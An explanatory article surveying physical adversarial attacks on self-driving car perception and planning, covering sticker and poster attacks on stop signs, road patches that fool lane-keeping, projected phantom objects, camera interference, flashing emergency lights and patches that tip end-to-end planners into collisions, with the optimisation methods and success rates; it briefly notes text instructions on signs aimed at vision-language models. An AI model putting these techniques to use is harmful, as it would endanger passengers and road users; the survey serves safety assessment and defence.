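# Can self-driving cars be safer than human drivers when their cameras and lidar can be attacked?

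## How does a self-driving car perceive the road, and what counts as an attack on it?

Software steers, accelerates and brakes a self-driving car, using sensor data instead of a driver's eyesight. Such cars now carry paying passengers. Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, has driven more than 200 million miles without a human driver, according to its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). The car maker Tesla opened its Robotaxi ride service in June 2025, according to its annual report, *Form 10-K* (2025). Many more people use Tesla's software in their own cars, where they have to supervise it. They have driven over 10 billion miles that way, according to Carscoops.

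All of these cars rely on neural networks, which are programs that learn from large numbers of examples instead of following rules written by an engineer. Someone who alters a network's input in a carefully computed way can often make it produce a wrong answer, even when a person would not be misled by the same input. How much this matters for road safety depends on how the car gets from camera images to a decision to brake.

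### From stop sign to brakes

In a modular self-driving system, engineers build perception, planning and control as separate stages, and each stage passes a defined result to the next. Chi, Msahli and colleagues describe the usual order of these stages in *Adversarial Attacks on Autonomous Driving Systems in the Physical World*.

The software receives each camera image as a grid of numbers that give the brightness of red, green and blue at every pixel. An object detector turns the grid into a list of rectangles, each with a label and a confidence score (such as "stop sign, 0.96"), and the software discards rectangles that score below a threshold. Some detectors find and label objects in a single pass. Others first propose regions and then classify each one, which Chi and colleagues describe as more accurate but slower. Slower detection leaves a moving car less time to brake.

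A tracker then links detections from one frame to the next. Tesla's cameras supply 36 frames a second, according to an October 2025 post by Ashok Elluswamy, the company's head of AI software, reproduced in Wallstreetcn's *Tesla's AI Head Reveals for the First Time the Methodology Behind FSD* (2025). At that rate, a car doing 50 km/h collects about 130 frames over the last 50 metres before the sign. Trackers typically report an object only after several matching detections, and keep it on the list if the detector then misses it for a few frames, so one misread frame usually has no effect.

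The planner receives the tracked sign along with the car's position, a map and the predicted paths of other road users. It plans a path that ends at the stop line, and a controller turns that path into brake commands. Braking at a moderate 3 metres per second squared, the car needs about 32 metres to stop. If the sign reaches the planner only in the last 10 metres, the car would have to brake at nearly 10 metres per second squared, which is about the limit of tyres on dry tarmac. An attacker therefore has to suppress the sign only during the part of the approach where the car must start braking to stop at the line.

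An attack's success can be measured at two levels. Component-level success is the share of frames or inputs on which the attack fools one part of the system, such as the detector. System-level success is the share of runs in which the whole vehicle does something wrong, such as passing the stop line or colliding. An attack can have a high component-level success rate without having a high system-level one.

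An end-to-end driving model has no such hand-overs. Elluswamy's post describes a single network that takes in pixels from several cameras, plus speed, sound, map and route data, and outputs control commands. By the post's figures, thirty seconds of video from seven cameras, cut into patches of 5 by 5 pixels, comes to about 1.5 billion inputs. The other data bring the total to around 2 billion, which the network has to reduce to a steering and an acceleration command. The car can slow for a stop sign without the network producing an entry such as "stop sign, 0.96", because training has linked images of stop signs to slowing.

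Elluswamy argues for this design on the grounds that the boundary between perception and planning is hard to draw. Chickens about to cross the road and geese that will stay put may look alike on a list of detected objects, but the car should respond to them differently. Training can also correct every part of a single network at once. Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* quotes the post: "The gradients flow all the way from controls to sensor inputs." Elluswamy concedes that such a system can be difficult to debug, but says the network can also output intermediate results that engineers can read, such as a 3D reconstruction of the scene.

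Waymo objects that engineers cannot easily find out how a pure end-to-end model reaches its decisions. Waymo has also replaced many specialised modules with fewer, larger models, so the contrast is no longer between hand-written rules and learning. But it insists on a separate onboard system that checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic law. This check helps against deception only if it does not rely on the same false picture of the road. If a stop sign is missing from the list of detected objects it uses, driving straight through the junction will appear legal.

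### What cameras, lidar and radar measure

A camera is a passive sensor that records the light a scene gives off or reflects. It captures colour, texture and lettering in fine detail, but a single image does not measure distance directly. Software has to infer distance from learned cues, or from the shift between two views of the same object. Darkness, glare, dirt and low contrast degrade the result.

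Lidar supplies its own light, so it works much the same at midnight as at noon. Waymo explains that the sensor sends out millions of laser pulses and measures how long each takes to bounce back. Light travels about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, so a pulse that returns after 200 nanoseconds has travelled 60 metres, to a surface 30 metres away and back. Together, the echoes form a point cloud, a set of 3D points on the surfaces around the car. Lidar does not record colour. Chi and colleagues note that rain, snow and fog can weaken or scatter the pulses. Very reflective objects also cause problems, and Waymo (2026) reported re-engineering its newest lidar partly to avoid distorted point clouds near reflective signs.

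Radar does the same with radio waves. It measures distance and speed and keeps working in rain, fog and dust, but it gives a coarser picture than lidar. Sensor fusion combines data from several sensors into one estimate of the surroundings.

The stop sign shows a limit of sensor fusion. Lidar can detect a flat plate on a pole, and radar may pick up an echo from the metal, but neither can detect the red paint or the word on it. Waymo uses its cameras to read street signs and the colours of traffic lights, so a car with all three sensors may still have only one that can read the sign. Waymo also uses a detailed map as an input, which can supply signs that were there when the company last updated it. By contrast, lidar and radar can both detect a solid body, such as a pedestrian or a parked lorry, without help from the camera.

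### Cameras alone, or cameras with lidar and radar

Tesla builds its cars around cameras. It began dropping radar in 2021 and announced the removal of its short-range ultrasonic sensors in 2022. Its purpose-built robotaxi, the Cybercab, uses only cameras, according to Caixin's *特斯拉无人驾驶出租车投入小批量运营 技术路线之争再起* (2026). Waymo's sixth-generation system has 13 cameras, 4 lidars and 6 radars, with overlapping fields of view that reach up to 500 metres, according to Waymo (2024).

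Tesla's *AI & Robotics* says that advanced AI for vision and planning is "the only way to achieve a general solution". According to Electrek (2022), the company reasons that people drive by sight on roads designed for sight, so a good enough network should manage with cameras too. Cameras are also cheaper than lidar, which matters because serving the American ride-hailing market alone would eventually take millions of vehicles, as Asterisk's *Seeing Like a Sedan* points out. The argument most relevant to attacks came from Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, who asked in April 2021, "When radar and vision disagree, which one do you believe?" His answer, quoted in *Tesla All In for Computer Vision*, was to trust vision because it was more precise, and to put the effort into vision instead of sensor fusion.

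Waymo replies that its sensors fail in different circumstances. When rain or grime limits a camera, lidar and radar still deliver data, and Waymo says the price of both has come down. In August 2026 the company wrote that its 200 million miles had settled the question, and that safe driverless operation at scale needs more than cameras. That claim is too strong, because the miles are evidence that cars with all three kinds of sensor can operate safely but provide little evidence about whether cars with only cameras could.

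Tesla's own experience offers better evidence of a gap. In October 2026, its Robotaxi service in Austin extended its closing time from 10 pm to 11 pm, and Musk said the main obstacle to later hours was avoiding pets that are hard to see at night, such as grey kittens on grey tarmac. Lambert (2026), in *Musk explains why Tesla Robotaxi is not running at night*, argues that lidar picks up exactly this sort of object because it doesn't depend on daylight or contrast. Musk did not draw that inference himself, but the physics supports it.

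The sensor disagreement Musk asked about can reveal an attack. If an attack fools the camera but not the lidar, the conflict between them is a warning that a camera-only car would not get. The car must still resolve that conflict, however. An attacker can fool either sensor to stop the car if the fusion system lets one sensor trigger the brakes, or to hide an obstacle if the system requires both to agree.

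### Who is driving: Levels 2 to 4

Engineers and regulators classify automation on a scale from Level 0 to Level 5, drawn up by the standards body SAE, originally the Society of Automotive Engineers. The levels that matter here differ in what they ask of the human, as EVKX's *Safety, Redundancy and Regulation* sets out:

- **Level 2, driver assistance.** The car steers and controls its speed, and a human must supervise at all times.
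- **Level 3.** The human may look away but must stay available, and the system has to allow time for that person to take in the situation again before handing over.
- **Level 4, driverless operation.** The car does all the driving within set areas and conditions, and has to deal with its own failures. No human supervises from the driver's seat.

Waymo's service operates at Level 4. Tesla's customer cars remain at Level 2, despite the name "Full Self-Driving". Tesla states in its annual report that the driver is responsible for staying fully engaged, and it describes Autopilot as meant for a fully attentive driver.

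A car's level of automation changes what an attack has to achieve. If a Level 2 car misses a stop sign, the driver can still see it and brake, so the attack succeeds only if the driver is inattentive, too slow, or also fooled. A Level 4 car has no driver supervising it, so an attack only has to cause an error in the automated system.

### Failure, deception and intrusion

The attacks considered here deceive a car through its sensors. The attacker changes what the cameras or lidar pick up from outside and never touches the computer. Accidental failures, such as the kitten in the dark or a camera blinded by the low sun, are a separate problem because they involve no attacker. Another separate problem is an intruder who breaks into the car's software, or into the system that sends out its updates, and issues commands directly, which can happen even when the sensors are working perfectly.

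The distinction affects how one counts the harm. Crash statistics already include accidental failures, because the cars met those conditions while driving, but they include deception only to the extent that someone has tried it on the road. Intrusion could affect more cars than deception, since a compromised update could reach a whole fleet, whereas a doctored sign affects the cars that pass it.

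An adversarial example is an input altered on purpose so that a learned model misinterprets it, though a person usually would not. Ordinary vandalism, such as sawing down a stop sign, falls outside this definition because it endangers human drivers as well as automated ones.

### The general formula

Nearly all the attacks in the research literature are versions of one optimisation problem, which Yan and Yin (2025), in *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving*, give in a slightly different notation:

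> choose d from the set D so as to maximise L( f(x + d), y )

Here *x* is the original input, such as a camera image, and *d* is the change the attacker makes to it. *D* is the set of changes the attacker allows. *f* is the model, so *f(x + d)* is its output on the altered input, and *y* is the correct answer. *L* is the loss, a number that is small when the output matches *y* and grows as the output gets further from it. The attacker alters the input to make the loss large, without changing the model, which was trained to make the loss small.

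In the textbook case, *D* contains every change that moves no pixel value by more than a small amount ε. To find a good *d*, the attacker computes the gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss changes as each pixel value increases. The attacker then raises each value by ε where the gradient is positive and lowers it by ε where the gradient is negative. To a first approximation, the loss rises by ε times the sum of the gradient's absolute values. Each term in that sum is tiny, but a five-megapixel image has millions of them and they all add to the loss, so a change too faint to notice can have a large effect. The approximation holds only close to *x*, so stronger attacks take many small steps and recompute the gradient after each.

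An attacker at the roadside cannot edit the pixels in the car's camera images directly, so *D* consists of changes a person can make by physically putting something into the scene. One example is an adversarial patch, a printed or displayed pattern computed to mislead a vision model. A patch can change the area it covers as strongly as the attacker likes, but it doesn't change the rest of the image. It also has to work from different distances and angles, in varying light and after the printer has shifted its colours, so attackers maximise the average loss over many simulated views instead of the loss on one image. For lidar, *x* is a point cloud and *d* adds, removes or shifts points.

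Attacks are named for the error the attacker wants to cause. A hiding attack makes the system miss a real object or sign, for instance by lowering a stop sign's score below the detector's threshold. An appearing attack makes the system detect an object or sign that is not there, which may cause the car to brake unnecessarily. An attacker can also aim for a specific wrong label, such as a speed limit in place of a stop sign, by minimising the loss for that label.

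### What the attacker knows

An attacker has to know the model's internal workings to compute the gradient. An attack that uses this knowledge is called a white-box attack, and one made without it is called a black-box attack. Some black-box attackers query the model repeatedly and use the scores or labels it returns to design the attack. Others design the attack on another model they have, then try it on the target. If it works there too, the attack is said to transfer.

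The risk to cars on the road depends largely on whether attacks developed on one system also work on another. Chi and colleagues observe that the strongest attacks mostly assume white-box access, meaning knowledge of a network's internals, while carmakers keep their networks confidential. Researchers therefore tend to work with open-source driving systems, such as Baidu's Apollo and openpilot, or with simulators, which are also far cheaper than buying cars and allow many more trials. A high success rate on one of those systems shows a real weakness in that system, but researchers have to test a commercial car to find out whether it shares the weakness.

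## How can a car's cameras be deceived?

Most of the well-known attacks on vision models exist only as image files. Yan and Yin's survey lists 50 of them and marks two as physical attacks. An attacker at the roadside needs the car's camera to record the pattern, and a pattern that works perfectly as an image file often fails once a camera has recorded it.

### Why a printed pattern fails

The textbook attack relies on millions of tiny changes, each of which must reach the pixel the attacker computed it for. If the attacker prints the altered picture and a car's camera photographs it from a distance, each camera pixel covers several of the original ones. Some of those are slightly too bright and others slightly too dark, so much of the change averages out. If the camera also moves sideways, the remaining pattern lands on different pixels. If the gradient there has the opposite sign, the change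 makes the correct answer more likely.

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) point out in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* that printing also introduces errors, because printers reproduce some colours badly, and that a camera may not register a change too small for people to see. Digital attacks also tend to alter the whole image, including the background, but an attacker can't control what is behind a real road sign.

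Earlier experiments found that ordinary adversarial examples often failed after minor changes in viewpoint or lighting. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) observe in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* that those results suggested real systems might not be at risk in practice.

### Optimising over many views

Athalye and colleagues then showed how to get round the problem, with a method they named expectation over transformation. The attacker stops optimising the pattern for one image and optimises its average effect over many simulated views:

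> choose x′ so as to maximise E[ log P(y′ | t(x′)) ] − λ · E[ d(t(x′), t(x)) ]

*x* is the original picture or surface and *x′* is the altered one. Each *t* is one way the surface might reach the model, such as with a particular distance, angle, brightness and printing error. *P(y′ | t(x′))* is the probability the model gives to *y′*, the wrong label the attacker wants, when it receives the view *t(x′)*. *E* is the average over randomly drawn views. In the second term, *d* measures how different the altered surface looks from the original, and λ sets how much weight the attacker gives to keeping the change inconspicuous.

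Suppose an attacker wants a model to label a stop sign as a speed limit, and considers views from nearby, from far away and from the side. With pattern A, the model gives "speed limit" a probability of 99% from nearby but only 1% in the other two views. With pattern B, it gives 60% in all three. An attacker who optimised for the nearby view alone would choose A. An attacker using expectation over transformation would choose B, because the average logarithm of the probability is higher for B (about −0.5) than for A (about −3.1). Pattern B produces the wrong label in all three views.

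No one can list every possible view, so the software draws a new random batch at each step, computes the gradient for each view and averages the results. Averaging keeps changes that help in most views and largely cancels those that help only at one exact alignment. The same approach works for solid objects. In a simple 3D rendering, each pixel is a weighted sum of the colors of points on the object's surface, plus a constant, so the software can use the gradient for the picture to compute the gradient for the surface colors.

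Athalye and colleagues tested the method on Inception-v3, a standard network for labelling photographs. They altered 1,000 images and applied 1,000 random transformations to each. On average, the network gave the attacker's label 96.4% of the time. They also 3D-printed a turtle with a surface pattern computed to make the network label it a rifle. In 100 photographs from many viewpoints, the network labelled it a rifle 82 times and a turtle twice. It labelled a baseball designed to pass for an espresso as an espresso 59 times and as a baseball 10 times.

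Making the pattern work from a wider range of views also makes it easier to see, because the attacker generally has to alter the surface more strongly. The researchers also had white-box access to their network, which only had to label a picture of one object, whereas a car first has to find the object in a street scene.

### Patches and posters on road signs

Eykholt and colleagues applied the idea to driving with Robust Physical Perturbations, or RP2. The method still averages over views, but it adds a mask that confines the changes to the sign, or to parts of it where they can pass for graffiti. It also penalises colours that a printer would get wrong. Some of the views are real photographs of signs at different distances and angles, because simulated views may miss physical effects.

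The attacker needs full knowledge of the network and physical access to the sign. The researchers trained two sign classifiers, one mainly on American signs and one mainly on German signs, and tried to make them classify a stop sign as a speed limit sign. They photographed the altered signs from fixed positions up to 12 metres away. They also filmed them from a car moving at up to 32 km/h and tested every tenth frame.

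A poster covering the whole stop sign fooled the first classifier in every stationary and drive-by image. Black and white stickers on a real sign fooled it in every stationary image and 84.8% of drive-by frames. The stickers fooled the second classifier in 80% of stationary images and 87.5% of drive-by frames. A design made to resemble written graffiti succeeded in only two thirds of stationary images.

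These high success rates are for the classifiers alone. The researchers cut the sign out of each image by hand, a step a car would have to do itself. When they cropped more loosely, the share of images that got the attacker's chosen label fell to 70% on one classifier and 60% on the other. Both classifiers still gave a wrong label in at least 90% of cases, which could be dangerous even when it wasn't the label the attacker chose.

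An object detector considers many overlapping rectangles of different sizes, and a hiding attack has to push the scores of all the rectangles around the sign below the detection threshold. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017), a reply to the RP2 work from the same year, reported that the altered signs did not deceive the standard detectors of the time. Eykholt's team soon produced an improved version of RP2 that attacked YOLO, a widely used family of single-pass detectors.

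By 2022 researchers had extended such attacks to greater distances. Jia, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles*, added blur and loss of resolution to the simulated views, because a camera in a moving car shakes and records a distant sign with few pixels. They designed the patterns on YOLOv5 and assumed that the attacker could not see inside the target car's network. Their patterns could make the detector miss a sign, detect one that was not there, or give a sign the wrong label.

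The researchers filmed more than 1,000 clips at distances up to 30 metres and angles up to 60 degrees, in sunshine, under cloud and at night. They reported that the attacks worked across these conditions, and that two of them also fooled a 2021 production car. An earlier attack they cite had a range of only 5 metres, which a car doing 50 km/h covers in less than half a second. At that speed, a car braking moderately needs slightly more than 30 metres to stop. Whether a hiding attack works beyond 30 metres therefore matters at least as much, because a car that has already seen the sign may have started to slow down.

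### Do patches still work on current detectors?

The answer depends partly on how researchers measure an attack's success. Many use mean average precision, a score that rewards a detector for finding objects and penalises it for drawing false or badly placed rectangles. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection*, show that this score exaggerates the danger. If a patch breaks the rectangle around a pedestrian into several small ones, the score falls sharply, but a car would probably still brake for the small rectangles. They therefore count an attack as successful only if at least one pedestrian in the image has no rectangle touching them.

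Patches remain a real weakness by this stricter measure. Cao and colleagues computed a patch on YOLOv5 alone, and it succeeded in 45% of images on that detector and in 35% to 61% of images on seven others. The attack therefore transfers substantially between detectors, although the test still favours the attacker in some ways. The researchers pasted the patches into the images digitally, put one on every pedestrian, and counted an attack as successful if the detector missed at least one pedestrian. They also found that patches computed on small images are less effective on the larger images used in driving, where a pedestrian fills less of the frame.

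In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tried to make a patch transfer better to other detectors by optimising it against two at once. They then tested it on SSD, a detector they had not used in the design. On a standard set of photographs, SSD's mean average precision was 52% with a plain white patch of the same size and 32% with the computed patch. The white patch is an important control because covering part of an object makes it harder to recognise, whatever the pattern. Zhu and colleagues also printed their patches and photographed them in real scenes, but they present those results only as pictures, without success rates.

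A more careful test of printed patches gave a less alarming result. In *Physical Evaluation of Naturalistic Adversarial Patches for Camera-Based Traffic-Sign Detection*, D'Urso, Sakib and colleagues (2026) mounted the patches on a stop sign in front of a small, stationary test car running YOLOv5. They trained the detector on images matched to the car's camera and compared three computed patches with plain white and black squares. The table gives the detector's average confidence that the sign was a stop sign, for the largest patches.

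| Distance from camera | No patch | White square | Black square | Computed patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 m | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.42–0.46 |
| 0.45 m | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.70–0.82 |
| 0.60 m | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.68–0.75 |
| 0.90 m | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.89–0.90 |

At the closest position, where the patch filled about 14% of the image, the computed patterns were clearly more effective than plain squares. At 0.60 metres the black square was more effective than any of the computed patterns, and at 0.90 metres the computed patterns had almost no effect. A car needs to recognise the sign early, so a patch that works only at close range is of limited use to an attacker.

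Newer detector designs can also be fooled, though it may be harder. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) presents an attack that needs only the scores a detector returns, and enlarges the patch only when progress stalls. The attack strongly suppressed detections by YOLOv5 and by Faster R-CNN, an older two-stage detector. Its effect on YOLOS, which uses the transformer design now common in AI, was weaker but still substantial. A small trial with printed patches suggested that the attack can still work when the viewpoint changes.

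Traffic light detection is vulnerable too. *Fool the Stoplight* (2025) describes patches that make a detector mistake a red arrow for a green one. The YOLOv8 detector resisted these attacks slightly better than YOLOv7, which the researchers attributed to better training methods.

Recent studies support a narrower claim than the early ones did. Patches still make downloadable detectors perform worse, and a patch made for one detector often works on others, but the effect of a printed patch depends heavily on its size and distance. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) notes from earlier tests on complete driving systems that even a high rate of missed detections may not change the car's behaviour.

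### Markings and patches on the road

A lane-keeping system finds the lane lines on either side of the car and steers between them. An attacker who makes the system detect those lines in the wrong place changes the steering without hiding any object.

Tencent's Keen Security Lab published the best-known demonstration in 2019, using a Tesla Model S with software from 2018. *Too Good to Be Safe*, by Jing, Tang and colleagues, describes how the team reverse-engineered enough of that software to feed altered camera images into the lane detector and read out the lanes it found. The team did not need to know how the detector's neural network worked. A search program tried many small markings and kept those that produced the clearest false lane and were hardest for a person to notice.

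The most effective markings were faint and narrow. Jing and colleagues attribute their success to the lane detector being too sensitive. A system that can follow worn paint may also treat a mark as a lane line when no driver would. When the researchers put matching stickers on a real road, the detector detected a false lane at distances from 15 metres down to 3, in both bright and dark conditions.

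They then drove the car through a crossroads in automatic steering mode. It followed the false line 5.1 metres sideways into the lane for oncoming traffic, averaging more than 40 km/h. This is stronger evidence than most attacks provide, because real stickers made a real commercial car steer the wrong way. But the demonstration took place at only one location, there was no success rate over many attempts, and Tesla has since replaced the software. The location also made the attack easier, because painted lines stop at a crossroads, so the car had no real line to follow instead.

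*Dirty Road Can Attack* (Sato, Shen and colleagues, 2020) describes an attempt to fool the lane-keeping system in OpenPilot, open-source driver assistance software that owners can install in ordinary cars. The attack uses a large patch with a pattern resembling dirt, which leaves the painted lane lines visible. The attacker needs to know how the system works internally, and must have a model of how the car moves and camera recordings from the targeted stretch of road.

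OpenPilot limits how quickly the steering can turn, so fooling one camera frame at 72 km/h moves the car sideways by at most 0.3 millimetres before the next frame arrives. The attack therefore has to succeed on many consecutive frames. Each success turns the car, which changes the position from which the camera sees the patch in the next frames. The usual averaging over views is not enough to handle this, so Sato and colleagues simulated the car's motion while they optimised the patch's pattern, with each new frame reflecting the steering error so far.

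The researchers counted a run as successful if the car left its lane within 2.5 seconds, a common estimate of how long drivers take to react to a hazard. In 80 scenarios built from recordings of real drives, the attack succeeded at least 97.5% of the time and took 0.9 seconds on average. With a 12-metre patch, the full method succeeded in 66% of scenarios, while expectation over transformation applied to single frames, without the motion model, succeeded in none. With a 36-metre patch, the rates were 100% and 50%. Drawing false lane lines within the 12-metre area worked in 2.5% of scenarios, which suggests that the stickers in the Tesla demonstration would have had little effect on a road with clear lane markings.

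The researchers added these patches to the recordings digitally. To check that the pattern still worked when printed, they built a paper road at one-twelfth scale and put OpenPilot's camera in front of it. They had designed the pattern to make the software steer 23.4 degrees to the left, and it steered 24.5 degrees to the left. Without the patch, it steered 0.9 degrees to the right. The effect held under 12 lighting levels, from the equivalent of sunset to an overcast midday.

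The team tested the attack in a Toyota by feeding the false lane data directly into the software, and nobody drove a real car over a full-size patch. They had no access to other companies' lane-keeping systems. Patches made for one of three versions of OpenPilot's lane model worked on the other versions only 63% of the time on average, so an attacker who guessed the wrong version would often fail.

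*Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (2025), a more recent study of OpenPilot, takes a similar shortcut. It covers road patches as well as patches on the back of the car ahead, which can disrupt the control of following distance. Only some patches cause a wrong prediction that leads to unsafe driving, so the experiments insert the expected errors into the network's output. This is reasonable for testing safeguards, but it doesn't show how often a physical patch would succeed against a current version of OpenPilot.

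### Projected objects

An attacker with a projector can change the scene without leaving anything behind. Ben Nassi and colleagues did this in their 2020 phantom attack, an appearing attack in which the camera records a projected image of an object that isn't there. Because a single image does not measure depth, a flat picture of a pedestrian can produce much the same pixels as a pedestrian standing on the road.

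Projecting an image is in one respect a simpler attack than using a patch, because the image looks like the real thing and the attacker does not have to compute an adversarial pattern or know the network's internals. A network that detects the projected figure may be working as its designers intended, so training it to recognise pedestrians better would not necessarily help.

Jing and colleagues knew of only one earlier attack demonstrated against the camera perception of a real Tesla, the phantom attack, which uses a projected image. They say its main limits are that it works only in the dark and that a driver, if there is one, can easily notice it. It needs darkness because a projector can only add light to a surface, and in daylight the surface is already so bright that the projected image has little contrast.

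### Interference with the camera itself

An attacker can also interfere with the camera itself, which affects everything in its view. The simplest way is to put a sticker on the lens. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) describes one with a computed pattern of dots, which appear in the image as inconspicuous blurs. The attacker doesn't have to alter each sign or object separately, but does need to reach the target car's camera.

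Other attacks work without contact. *Is Your Autonomous Vehicle Safe?*, by Liao, Yan and colleagues, reviews earlier research and describes several that use light or sound. A strong light can temporarily blind a camera, and researchers showed in 2022 that a finely controlled laser can change the apparent colour of a traffic light. Ultrasound can disturb the mechanism that stabilises some cameras, which blurs the image until objects become hard to detect. However, a beam of light has to reach the lens of a moving car, and ultrasound only works on cameras whose stabiliser responds to it.

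Liao and colleagues' 2025 study examines electromagnetic interference. A camera chip typically records only one colour at each pixel, in a repeating pattern of red, green and blue. The camera sends this data row by row, and software fills in the other two colours at each pixel. An injected signal can make some rows go missing, so later rows move up into the wrong place. The software then mistakes one colour for another, and bands of false colour appear across the picture.

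Earlier experiments had produced such bands with real equipment close to the camera. Liao and colleagues simulated them on 10,000 street images and ran three networks that detect traffic objects. Scores are again mean average precision, here on a scale from 0 to 1. On motorways, the networks scored 0.74–0.78 without interference and 0.21–0.24 at the most severe level (13 to 20 bands). In city streets, scores fell from 0.77–0.81 to 0.31–0.35. The mildest level (up to six bands) lowered scores by less than 0.1 in city streets but by about 0.16 on motorways. The networks' scores for marking out the drivable road surface fell less, from about 0.92 to 0.79 on motorways.

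Real interference might not behave exactly like the simulation. The researchers compared the two on 100 images, using 12 detectors, and found no statistically significant difference in the damage. That is encouraging for the method, but such a small comparison could have missed a difference. The real images also came from a laboratory set-up in which the camera photographed existing pictures, so they provide little evidence of how reliably an attacker could disturb a camera on a moving car.

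### Emergency lights as an accidental attack

Ordinary flashing lights can have a similar effect without any attacker. *PaniCar* (Feldman, Shams and colleagues, 2025) starts from 16 documented crashes in which Teslas on Autopilot hit parked emergency vehicles. Investigators had identified driver distraction as a primary cause, but that does not explain why the cars failed to respond. The researchers suspected that the flashing lights made the emergency vehicles harder for the cars to detect.

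Researchers parked a car fitted with emergency lights and filmed it through the front camera of a 2023 Tesla Model 3, for 15 seconds with the lights off and 15 with them on. They then ran four widely available object detectors on the footage. With the lights off, the detectors' confidence scores for the car stayed above 0.9. With the lights on, the scores fluctuated, and those of three detectors, including the fairly recent YOLOv9, dropped below 0.4 at times. In one pair of frames, SSD's score was 0.98 with the lights off and 0.03 with them on.

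Glare inside the lens is probably the cause. The light scatters and changes the car's colours in the image, and the detector's confidence rises and falls with the flashes. In one test, the confidence of all four detectors rose and fell about 1.3 times a second, the same frequency that a light sensor pointed at the lamps measured. Confidence varied similarly in recordings from six other driver assistance cameras and a smartphone.

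Darkness made the problem much worse. In one test, a Faster R-CNN detector's confidence fell no lower than 0.95 in bright daylight but dropped to 0.59 in complete darkness. The type of light also mattered. The same detector lost hardly any frames with one set of blue lights, but with a red and blue set its confidence fell below 0.4 in about a fifth of frames.

Feldman and colleagues ran three common trackers on Faster R-CNN's output, but the trackers did not make up for the lost detections. A tracker should in principle bridge short gaps in detection, but these may have failed because a dip in confidence can outlast the few frames that a tracker bridges. The camera in that test recorded 24 frames a second, so one cycle of the lights lasted about 18 frames.

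An attacker could cause the same effect deliberately by switching on such a light near a road at night, without computing a pattern or knowing anything about the car's neural network. The result would be less predictable than with a designed patch, because the detector may recover between flashes.

No one has proved that this caused the Tesla crashes. Feldman and colleagues used Tesla's camera but could not obtain its detector, and Tesla may train its networks on many more night scenes with flashing lights. When the researchers reported their findings, the US road safety regulator gave the hypothesis some support, replying that it knew of driver assistance systems that had "not responded appropriately" to emergency lights in some circumstances. Tesla thanked them for the information but said that its programme for rewarding people who report security flaws did not cover adversarial changes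 to the environment.

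## Are driving models that act directly on images or read text easier to mislead?

Most of the camera attacks described so far falsify one intermediate result, such as a detected stop sign or the position of a lane line. They succeed only if the rest of the software turns that error into bad driving. With an end-to-end driving model, an attacker can target the planned path itself. Some newer systems also use a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and answers in words. Such a model can read signs, so an attacker can try to give it an instruction written on one.

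That gives attackers new targets, but it doesn't prove that the newer models are easier to mislead. None of the studies below ran the same attack on a modular system and an end-to-end one under equal conditions.

### Aiming at the path

The general formula for an attack is the same, but the attacker tries to make a path or steering command wrong instead of a list of objects. An attacker with white-box access can find which pixels affect the steering by using the same gradients that engineers use to train the whole network at once.

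*UniAda* (2026) describes a single faint pattern that disturbs both steering and speed across a whole sequence of images. The pattern caused a steering error of more than 3.5 degrees on 96.3% of images, but the attacker has to add it to the image data digitally. *AD²* (2026) notes that researchers have only recently begun to study attacks on end-to-end systems, and that their studies often assume the attacker has unrealistic inside knowledge.

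A wrong turn by an end-to-end system may also be harder to explain. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) names lack of interpretability as one of the main problems with these systems.

### Tipping the choice between candidate paths

Many recent planners choose from a fixed set of candidate paths. A network scores each path using the camera images, and the planner takes the one with the highest score. Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues (2026), in *Off the Rails*, attack that last step. Suppose the path that stays in the lane scores 0.62 and a path that hits the car ahead scores 0.57. The attacker only has to shift the difference by a little more than 0.05 to make the planner choose the path that hits the car.

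Picking the highest score gives the attacker no useful gradient, because the output doesn't change at all until another candidate wins. The researchers therefore replaced the choice with a weighted average while they computed the attack:

> average path = Σ softmax(β · score of path v) · path v

The softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and a larger β gives more of the weight to the leading candidate. The average path changes smoothly with the pixels, so the attacker can adjust them to make the path dangerous, sending the car straight ahead at speed, sideways off the road, or into abrupt braking. An attack that only disrupted the network's internal representation of the scene, without aiming at dangerous driving, left the collision rate of DiffusionDrive, one of the four planners tested, practically unchanged.

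The tests used recorded drives from the NAVSIM benchmark, and the attacker knew each planner's internals. The table gives the percentage of scenarios that ended in a collision that was the car's fault. The two tests have separate baselines.

| Planner | Digital test: no attack | Digital test: altered front image | Patch test: no attack | Patch test: random patch | Patch test: computed patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
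| DiffusionDrive | 1.0 | 38.4 | 1.3 | 2.2 | 13.6 |
| GTRS-DP | 11.3 | 50.7 | 9.3 | 9.2 | 10.7 |
| GTRS-Aug | 9.5 | 45.0 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 9.1 |
| GTRS-Dense | 7.9 | 25.8 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 2.9 |

The alarming digital results require an attacker to intercept the camera feed inside the car, and someone with that access may have simpler ways to cause a crash. (The paper's conclusion gives collision rates of up to 60.4%, but that number matches GTRS-DP's off-road rate in the results.) The patch results are closer to what someone could do from outside the car. The patches had a large effect on DiffusionDrive and a slight effect on GTRS-DP. However, the researchers pasted them onto vehicles in the recorded images, covering half of each vehicle's outline, rather than printing them. The recorded traffic also could not react to the car.

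None of the four planners had a separate safety check on the chosen path. GTRS-Aug and GTRS-Dense score each candidate path for collision risk, but they compute those scores from the same images the attacker has altered. Bouzidi and colleagues recommend an explicit safety filter between the planner and the controls, similar to the onboard check Waymo describes. A filter that used lidar to locate the car ahead would not depend on the altered images.

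### Leading a car to the wrong destination

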